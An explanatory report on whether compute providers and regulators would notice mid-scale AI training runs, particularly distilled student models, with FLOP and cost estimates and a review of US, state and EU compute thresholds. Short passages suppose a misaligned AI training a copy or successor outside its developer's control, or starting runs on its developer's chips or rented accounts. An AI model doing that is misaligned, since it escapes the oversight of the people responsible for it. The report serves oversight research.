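# Whether cloud providers and regulators would see a mid-scale AI training run

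## What counts as seeing a training run

Developers train AI models on thousands of specialized chips, which many of them rent from companies that own data centers. Researchers and some governments see an opportunity for oversight, because these companies could track who uses their chips and tell an authority when a customer trains a powerful model. Most such proposals aim at the largest training runs. It is much less clear whether anyone outside would notice a small one, especially one that trains a capable "student", a model that learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and can need hundreds or thousands of times less computing than the biggest models.

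This kind of training is usually called distillation. A developer gives the teacher model many questions or tasks, keeps the answers, and trains the student model to reproduce them. The student is usually smaller, and it benefits from the computing that somebody already did to train the teacher.

### Why the question comes up

Plans to govern AI through computing depend on two conditions, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model that somebody can train below the legal limit must stay harmless. Either condition can fail without anyone breaking a rule, and better training methods alone could cause this. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a run shrinks fiftyfold in about three and a half years, and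 at the fast end in just under one. The range is too wide to be a good basis for planning, but even the slow end is a problem for a rule with a fixed limit. Distillation adds to the difficulty because it lets a developer reach a given ability with less computing today, provided a stronger model already exists to learn from.

A model well behind the frontier can still matter. Barnett counts as dangerous both systems that could cause a catastrophe themselves and weaker ones that could speed up AI research and so help build a dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few, so Barnett argues that preventing the training is far easier than containing the finished model. If that is right, detecting a run in progress is much more useful than detecting it after it has ended.

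Some researchers also fear that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, could train a smaller copy of itself, or a successor, outside the developer's control. This scenario is speculative, but it matters for oversight because an AI with limited access to chips would naturally choose a small run, and because most monitoring proposals are designed for human customers.

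### Four degrees of visibility

"Noticing" a training run can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about whether providers can see training comes from mixing them up. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) supplies most of the distinctions. It studies compute providers, which make chips available to others, typically by renting them out over the internet and letting the customer decide what to run. This business is also called cloud computing or infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The paper gives these companies four possible roles in regulation: securing the hardware and models, keeping records, verifying facts about customers and their work, and cutting off customers who break the rules. It treats reporting to an authority separately.

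They use "verification" for two different tasks. A provider can check who the customer is and who owns or controls it, as a bank does in a know-your-customer (KYC) check. It can also work out what the customer is doing with the chips. Separating these tasks gives four degrees of visibility, which a rented van roughly illustrates.

| Degree | A rented van | Rented AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The hire firm's books show two days' rental and 600 kilometers driven. | A usage log or invoice shows how many chips an account used, and for how long. |
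| Identified | The firm knows who really has the van. | The provider knows which person or company really controls the account. |
| Recognized | The firm knows that the van carried the contents of a house. | Somebody at the provider knows that the job was a training run, and roughly how large. |
| Reported | The firm tells an authority about the trip. | An authority receives that information. |

A training run can leave a record without being identified as one, because other kinds of work could leave the same record. The log may list the chips even though nobody has looked into the company named on the account or worked out what the chips were doing, and no authority has heard of the run.

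The degrees do not always come in order. A provider might recognize a job as training without knowing who is behind the account, and a developer might report its own run to a regulator while its provider remains unaware of it. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases a provider should disclose what it knows only when the law requires, for instance in response to a warrant. They leave open the possibility of a duty to report proactively in other cases, such as a large training run. Even without proactive reporting, investigators could use the provider's records to trace a harmful model back to a real customer after an incident.

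Whether these records are enough depends on what they are for. Records that investigators open only after something has gone wrong could be enough for a government that relies on legal liability, and Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not fit such a regime. But if a government wants to stop certain runs from finishing, someone has to recognize and report them while they are still under way.

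Heim and colleagues argue that providers could probably tell large-scale training from other work, and estimate how much computing it used, from information they mostly hold already and without reading the customer's code or data. Their claim concerns large workloads, and the paper deliberately limits its proposals to customers in a position to build frontier systems, whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, to spare everyone else the burden and the loss of privacy. A mid-scale run would escape attention under such a scheme partly by design.

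### Whose run it is

Who could notice a run also depends on who is behind it.

The simplest case is an ordinary customer that rents chips from a provider and has no other tie to it. KYC checks and billing records suit this case best, and such customers use plenty of computing. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used some 10% to 15% of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Ownership is more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding around 71% of global AI computing in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Rules that bind only these five companies could therefore cover most of the chips, but would miss nearly three tenths.

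A developer may instead use its own allocation, meaning chips in its own data centers or chips that a close partner has already set aside for it. A student run takes up a small slice of what a large developer has, and it requires no new contract and involves no new customer to check. Heim and colleagues want their rules to apply here too, and say that a company should not be able to escape them by labeling its use internal. Even so, when the company that keeps the records also trains the model, outsiders mostly learn what it chooses or is required to tell them.

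An AI acting without permission could in principle start a run within its developer's allocation or on chips rented through an account in somebody's name. The hardware would produce usage records in both settings, but the name on the account may be genuine and still not belong to the person or AI that started the job. In the other two cases, the developer or customer knows about the run, though outsiders may not. Here, the developer also has to notice the run before it can report it.

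### Measuring a run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored in a format that allows for fractions. A language model contains up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions of the next fragment of text. The number of operations depends roughly on the number of parameters and the amount of text the model processes.

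Chips built for this kind of work are called accelerators. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design that began in computer gaming, and the usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, on the market since 2022. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. No real job keeps it at that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The share of peak speed that a job actually achieves is its utilization, and 40% is a reasonable working figure. The size of a run then follows from a multiplication:

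total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in one hour of work (a GPU-hour). A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 700,000 GPU-hours, which is 1,000 chips running for a little over four weeks. Construction Physics puts a typical AI data center at around 100,000 H100 equivalents, so that run would occupy 1% of one such site for a month.

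Published figures for "training compute" normally exclude the experiments that come before the final run that produces a model, and Epoch AI uses the term this way. Counting the experiments can reverse a comparison between models. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 took less computing to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but thinks it likely that developing GPT-5 took more once the experiments are included. A provider's invoice covers both the experiments and the final run, so even an accurate bill doesn't measure the size of the final run.

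### How large the largest runs are

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and in September 2026 its summary of findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), Internazionale's Italian version of a New York Times article, has since given a higher figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than fifty million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018.

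Both numbers are outside estimates. The large companies publish no details of how they train, as Internazionale points out, and little beyond informal guesswork exists for other closed models of 2026. The Astra figure fits what OpenAI has disclosed. The company described the run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would take more than nine months to perform 10^27 FLOP. Newer chips two and a half times as fast would take about four months, which is plausible for a flagship model.

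Estimates of this sort can easily be off by a factor of two. For GPT-2, a 2019 model about which far more is public, Internazionale gives 5 × 10^21 operations and Construction Physics gives 2.3 × 10^21. When a developer reveals too little to calculate training computing directly, Epoch AI has inferred it from the model's test scores. That method would probably overstate the computing used to train a distilled student, because the student's scores depend a good deal on the computing used for its teacher.

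For judging oversight, the exact size of the largest training run matters less than how far below it a mid-scale run falls. Frontier scale now means about 10^26 FLOP and above, and mid-scale means roughly 10^23 to 10^25, which is 50 to 5,000 times less than Grok 4. Mid-scale runs are still substantial. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, took about 2.6 × 10^24 operations by Internazionale's figures, and GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25, is just above the range. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a run that led the field in 2022 is now one of many. Even the public runs are hard to count. Epoch AI's projections cover only notable models, and it warns that the number of published models trained with around 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times what it projects.

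### Limits on the total and limits on capacity

A rule about large training runs can cap the total FLOP that go into a model, however long that takes, or it can apply to the computing power someone has available at one time, whatever they do with it. For the rented van, this is the difference between a rule on kilometers driven and a rule on the size of the vehicle. Barnett's plan for restraining AI uses both. Governments would ban training above a set total and, to enforce the ban, move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers.

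A limit on total computation and a limit on computing capacity can classify the same run differently. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days, while 1,000 of them need nearly ten months. A limit on total computation treats these runs alike. A capacity limit of, say, 10,000 chips would cover the three-day run but not the ten-month one. It would also cover a company that used 20,000 chips only to answer its customers' questions.

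A provider can check a capacity threshold against its own records, because it knows how many chips each account has at any moment. Checking a threshold on total compute means adding up months of use and working out which hours belonged to one training run and which to experiments or other work. A record of the jobs is therefore not enough to show whether a run crossed the threshold, because someone also has to recognize which jobs were part of it.

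## Estimating how much computing a student model needs

An overseer can roughly estimate the computing a training run needs from two numbers, the model's parameter count and the number of tokens it learns from. A token is a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes in one step, often a short word or part of a longer one. The overseer can also use these numbers to work out roughly how many chips training a student model would occupy, for how long and at what price.

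### From tokens to GPU-hours

To read or write one token, a model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Training costs three times as much. After every prediction, the training program works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice the work of the prediction itself. The usual rules of thumb are therefore:

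training FLOP ≈ 6 × student's parameters × tokens

teacher's FLOP ≈ 2 × teacher's active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any single token, and in many large models they are only a small share of the total. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The training rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3. Epoch AI lists 4.0 × 10^24 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the V3 base model further, so the rule's estimate is about right. The rule is less accurate for small models that process long texts, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses a corrected formula for them.

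The last step is to divide by the 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP that an H100 performs in an hour at 40% utilization. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) provides some support for the 40% figure. It cites 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on chips of the H100's generation, and assumes 25% to 35% for older chips.

### Three reference runs

Three hypothetical student models cover most of the range that matters for oversight. The smallest run fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) by training it a little further on text from the teacher. The other two runs train a model from scratch.

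| | Fine-tuned student | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 5 billion | 4 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Training FLOP | about 10^21 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| GPU-hours | 670 | 135,000 | 1.5 million |
| Chips and time | 8 for 3.5 days | 256 for 22 days | 1,024 for 60 days |
| Rent at $2.82 per GPU-hour | $1,900 | $380,000 | $4.2 million |
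| Rent at $5.97 per GPU-hour | $4,000 | $800,000 | $9 million |

The small student needs 6 × 8 billion × 4 trillion, or 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing by 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour gives the 135,000 GPU-hours. The large student needs about 240 times less computing than Grok 4, and the small one about 2,600 times less. The fine-tuned student needs about half a million times less than Grok 4, and 100 times less than the bottom of the mid-scale range.

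These totals leave out the teacher's computing, which a legal limit might or might not count. Dividing one rule by the other shows that the teacher's computing, as a fraction of the computing used to train the student, equals the teacher's active parameters divided by three times the student's parameters. If a teacher the size of DeepSeek-R1 processes every token once, that fraction is 18% for the large student, 39% for the fine-tuned one and 154% for the small one. If the developer buys the teacher's answers over the internet, this computing happens on someone else's chips.

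### What the runs would cost to rent

The two rental rates in the table are a market average and a large cloud company's price. The average comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, which combines prices from cloud companies, marketplaces and contract surveys into an hourly index. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* showed $2.82 per H100 in mid-November 2026. The higher rate is Amazon's price for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance. It comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), which found prices from $1.49 at a marketplace to $6.98 at Microsoft.

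Advertised prices tend to be higher than what customers pay. In mid-October, the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of transactions at smaller cloud companies was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius, one of these smaller companies, had just raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

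Prices also change a lot over time, and they have risen lately, which is unusual for a chip from 2022. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips available without a long contract had sold out. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive told investors that customers renewing multiyear rentals of this generation had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026)). For the large student, finding 1,024 available chips for two months could be harder than paying for them.

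Even at Amazon's price, training the large student costs less than the tens of millions of dollars where Heim and colleagues' proposals start to apply. Training the fine-tuned student costs about as much as a good laptop.

### How published students compare

DeepSeek's own student models are the closest match for the fine-tuned run. In early 2025 the company trained six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions from an intermediate version of R1, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens.

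But DeepSeek went through the set two or three times, so a 32-billion-parameter student processed 9 to 13 billion tokens. That takes 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 1,200 to 1,700 GPU-hours, about twice the reference run. It would still cost less than $5,000 at the market rate. Writing the solutions took more computing than the length of the final set suggests, because DeepSeek generated several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones.

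The Chinese company Alibaba used a more demanding form of distillation for its Qwen3 models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six students, five with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and one with 30 billion in total. Alibaba first trained them on text that a larger Qwen3 model had generated. Each student then generated its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each possible next token closer to the teacher's. The teacher has to process these answers during training. For an 8-billion-parameter student and the larger of the two Qwen3 teachers, which has 22 billion active parameters, this processing takes almost as much computing as training the student on the same tokens.

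*Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a small model for school mathematics, calls such expenses hidden costs of distillation. Training against R1's probabilities requires R1's parameters and would have needed at least one extra eight-chip server to host R1 as the teacher. The developers instead trained without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This took 13,109 GPU-hours on a single server, or about 68 days, and cost $26,000 at the $2 an hour they assumed. Reinforcement learning can therefore also produce a specialized model on very little hardware, though by this comparison distillation may be quicker.

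The best accounts from 2026 point the same way. *MedPsy* (2026) concerns two medical models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, built on Qwen3, and it breaks down the hours unusually clearly:

| Part of the work | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Generating the training data | about 8,000 |
| Fine-tuning | about 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 150 |
| Whole project, including trials, failed runs and evaluation | about 30,000 |

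Training the students took only 3% of the main pipeline's hours, and the whole project took nearly four times as long as that pipeline. The project ran on a cluster of 240 chips, and each fine-tuning job used 32 of them. An estimate from the training rule alone would capture a tiny part of the computing this customer used. Even so, the whole project would have cost only about $85,000 at the market rate.

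The teacher doesn't need to be large either. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) trains Qwen3 students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in mathematics, using a teacher with 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active. Running this teacher takes far less computing per token than training the 4-billion-parameter student.

None of these projects trained a student from scratch, so they can't be used to check the two larger reference runs. For those runs, the assumption to check is the number of training tokens. An older rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, puts the most compute-efficient amount of training at about 20 tokens per parameter. By August 2025, recent open-weight models were using about 20 times that, or 400 tokens per parameter, according to a finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The small student is in line with this at 500, but the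 large student gets only about 70. At 400 tokens per parameter, the large student would need 28 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the reference figure and just above the mid-scale range. The reference figure of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore best treated as the size of a run that saves compute by training on fewer tokens and relies on a teacher or very good data to compensate.

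### When a teacher saves computing

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested whether a teacher can make up for it. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and compared each student with a model of the same size that had learned directly from ordinary text. They measured cross-entropy, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the teacher's written answers.

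From these experiments they fitted a formula that predicts a student's cross-entropy from its size, the number of tokens and the quality of its teacher, to within about 1%. They then asked how best to spend a given amount of computing, using this sum:

total FLOP ≈ student's training + teacher's predictions + teacher's training

Whether distillation saves computing depends on whether the developer must also train the teacher. If the developer must train a teacher for this student alone, putting all of the computing into training the student directly always produces a better model. If a good teacher already exists, distillation produces the better model, but only up to a certain amount of computing, beyond which direct training does just as well. That amount is higher for larger students, so a 70-billion-parameter student has more to gain from a teacher than an 8-billion-parameter one.

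Training a student takes little computing only when somebody else has already trained the teacher. The scaling law also gives a reason to doubt the most alarming estimates. At 4 trillion tokens the small student may be near or past the point where a teacher stops helping, but the experiments stopped at an eighth of that number, so nobody can be very confident about this. The experiments also measured how well models predict English web text, so the fine-tuning results are better evidence for a developer who wants a student to solve mathematics problems.

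A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher past a certain point made the student worse because the student could no longer imitate it, a problem known as the capacity gap. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that even teachers weaker than the student could help. In a test with 300 billion tokens, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher produced a student that did better on practical tasks than one taught by an 8-billion-parameter model. All of this work used small models. If these results hold for larger ones, keeping the best models away from would-be copiers will limit what their students can learn less than one might expect.

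### What a student can and cannot do

A "capable" student may be good at only some tasks. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student reportedly beat o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released only months earlier, on several standard tests (*AraReasoner*, 2025). *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still uses five students from the same family in its experiments. But the students learned from a narrow set of examples. By DeepSeek's figures, mathematics and code made up about three quarters of the examples and over 90% of the tokens. Nearly all the examples were a single question and answer, which DeepSeek warned might limit longer conversations. R1 itself could not use tools such as search engines, so its students could not learn that from it.

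Test scores for Qwen's small models show which abilities need a larger model. The figures come from *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which credits distillation with "remarkably reduced costs and efforts" in building the small models. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, gives an idea of what a large model could do in early 2025, though it was not the small models' teacher.

| Test | Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | DeepSeek-R1 |
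|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 68 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 49 | 67 | 72 | 84 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 22 | 47 | 46 | – |
| Hard open-ended requests (Arena-Hard V2) | 6 | 30 | 46 | – |

The 8-billion-parameter model follows instructions as well as R1 did but scores 12 points lower on broad knowledge, although the two teams may have run the tests slightly differently. A 4-billion-parameter model does as well as the 8-billion-parameter one in mathematics, but the larger model is clearly better on hard open-ended requests. This makes sense, since a method for solving equations fits into a small model more easily than a large collection of facts does.

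Scores on such tests also overstate how useful a model is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stir it caused. If so, R1's students were surely no more useful. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks (ones where a model works through many steps by itself) that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A student of one of these models has much more to learn than a student of R1 did.

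A student model can therefore matter for oversight even if it is not a small copy of a frontier model. It may be good at one task and mediocre at the rest, and whether it is dangerous depends on which task that is.

### Starting from a free model

The fine-tuned student's total leaves out much of the computing behind it, because another company used that computing to train the model the developer downloaded. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for the leading open-weight models of late 2025 and early 2026 mostly fall between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A fine-tuning run of 10^21 FLOP adds about 0.02% to that.

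How good that free model is depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about that far apart. Seven months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated three months and 7 points. The lag is longer in some fields. In cybersecurity it is six to seven months, according to an October 2026 finding, which had GLM 5.3 as the best open model. Even so, GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

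Four months is probably a low estimate. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data may exaggerate the gap, though, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them in a degraded form. A lag of four to eight months would fit all of these estimates reasonably well.

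Someone who can accept a model several months behind the frontier has little reason to train one from scratch. Fine-tuning a downloaded model takes about 2,000 times less computing than training the large student. The larger reference runs remain relevant for developers who want something that no open model offers, such as a different design or full control over what the model has learned. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows roughly what such a developer could achieve with somewhat more computing. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores it at 148, against 147 for Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier and took over eighty times as much computing. The margins of error on the two scores overlap almost completely, and Epoch AI labels its computing estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but the difference in computing is far too large for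 these uncertainties to explain.

### If the assumptions are off by a factor of two

If training uses twice as many tokens as estimated, the FLOP, the GPU-hours and the bill all double. If the chips reach only 20% of their peak speed instead of the assumed 40%, the GPU-hours and the bill also double, but the FLOP total stays the same.

| | Fine-tuned student | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|
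| FLOP with half the tokens | 5 × 10^20 | 9.6 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| FLOP with twice the tokens | 2 × 10^21 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| GPU-hours at 20% utilization | 1,300 | 270,000 | 3 million |
| GPU-hours at 20% utilization with twice the tokens | 2,700 | 540,000 | 6 million |

Utilization is more likely to be lower than estimated than higher, since no published figure here comes near 80%. An inexperienced team could easily lose half its chips' time to crashes and waiting. With both errors, the large student model would occupy 1,024 chips for eight months, or 4,096 chips if it still had to finish in 60 days. The choice between these matters under any rule that counts chips.

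An overseer who works backward from a provider's records will overestimate the computing if they assume too high a utilization. If they see 1.5 million GPU-hours and assume 40% utilization, they will arrive at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, when a badly run job may have performed only half that. Still, the small student needs about 200 times the computing of the fine-tuned one, and the large student needs 11 times that of the small one, so an error by a factor of two or even four in either direction would seldom lead anyone to mistake one kind of run for another.

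## Checking the run against training-compute thresholds

An overseer who has estimated a training run's compute can compare it with the legal thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which determine which developers must disclose something. The small and large student models exceed the lowest threshold, but it requires little more than paperwork from their developers. If only the compute used to train the students themselves is counted, none of the three reference runs is large enough to require its developer to notify an authority.

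### The thresholds and what they require

The first US rule of this kind was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including runs they were still planning. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes the order as proof that a government can run such a reporting system, though nobody tested how accurate reports would be from a company that wanted to mislead. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

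California and New York have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current version in March 2026, and it copies much of California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The White House was urging Congress that month to override state AI laws, so neither law is certain to last.

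California and New York both regulate "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The two laws have the same scope apart from a few New York qualifiers, such as an exemption for academic research at universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

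The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the European market. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), where it is one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

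| Rule | Training FLOP | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report current and planned training to the federal government | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report when releasing the model; report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
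| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a report when releasing the model; report serious incidents to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as a guide | Keep documentation and publish a summary of the training data | In force since August 2025 |

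The United Kingdom relies on developers to submit their models for testing voluntarily.

The EU's two-week notification period, reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, can start before training ends. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer may have to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and must then rebut the presumption of systemic risk if it disagrees. This notification requirement is the only rule now in force that is likely to alert an authority to a particular run while someone could still stop it.

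The state laws require much less disclosure about training. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the report that accompanies a new model must give its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The developer doesn't have to include the training compute or the dates of the run. Large developers must also file a statement with the state before they develop a frontier model there, but it covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Officials might not be able to tell from these documents how many models the company has trained.

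### Where the reference runs fall

| Reference run | EU general-purpose, 10^23 | EU systemic risk, 10^25 | California and New York, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned student | 100 times below | 10,000 times below | 100,000 times below |
| Small student | 1.9 times above | 52 times below | 520 times below |
| Large student | 21 times above | 4.8 times below | 48 times below |

Most of these gaps are too wide for an error in the estimates to change which thresholds a run exceeds. But if the large student's developer used as many tokens per parameter as recent open models do, the run would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, though it would still be about an eighth of 10^26. The small student is close to the lowest threshold and would fall just below it with half as many tokens.

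GPT-4 would fall short of the state laws' 10^26 FLOP threshold by a factor of almost five. Kimi K2.5 scores about as well as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, but estimates put Kimi's training compute below 10^25 FLOP and Grok 4's above 10^26. The Commission has more freedom than the states because it can designate a model as a systemic risk on other criteria even if training took less than 10^25 FLOP. It must first know about the model, which is easy for a famous open model but hard for one its developer keeps private.

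### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the training rule, that much compute would train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but changed it because the smallest models among its original examples came from academics and nonprofits, and it didn't think those models represented the ones the law should cover.

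A model above this threshold counts as general-purpose if it can also generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Office, which handles these rules within the Commission, receives the documentation only if it requests it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license may not have to provide the documentation. A run like the small or large student can therefore fall under EU law without EU regulators learning of it.

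Training compute is only a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines include examples of models that used 10^24 FLOP but fall outside the rules because they only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. An unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose even below 10^23 FLOP. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

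California and New York use a similar test. Their laws apply only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A student that does one dangerous thing well and everything else badly could fall outside all of these laws, however much computing went into it. An overseer worried about a specialized student may therefore be wrong to start with the FLOP total.

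### Whether the teacher's computing counts

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as legislators originally passed it, counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another frontier model and the final training run had cost more than $5 million in compute. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

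Developers would have calculated the cost from average published prices for US cloud computing at the start of training. At the median advertised rate of $3.53 per H100-hour, $5 million buys 1.4 million GPU-hours, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The clause would therefore have worked like a compute threshold fifty times lower than 10^26 FLOP. The large student would have cost $5.3 million, just above the limit, and the small student less than a tenth of the limit. Because the limit was in dollars, the number of runs the law covered would have risen and fallen with rental prices.

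Even this clause would have missed many student models, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. They would have covered a leading AI company making a smaller version of its own model, but not a startup distilling a competitor's model on rented chips.

An earlier draft from the New York State Senate went further. It set no minimum cost for distilled models, so even a student as cheap as the fine-tuned one could have counted if its teacher was a frontier model and its developer was large enough. It also required newcomers that planned to spend enough to become large developers to send the state a safety plan before training began. The legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill, and the 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause and both cost limits.

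The current New York law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A student model trained from scratch on a teacher model's answers is not a modification of the teacher, so on a plain reading the teacher's training doesn't count toward the student's total. The definition contains nothing about the computing used to generate synthetic data. California's law, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, has the same 10^26 threshold and describes a frontier developer in the same words.

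The EU counts more compute, requiring developers to include synthetic data generation as well as pre-training and fine-tuning in their totals, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a teacher the size of DeepSeek-R1 processes every token once, counting its compute raises the small student's total from 1.9 × 10^23 to 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the large student's from 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^24. Neither increase crosses another threshold.

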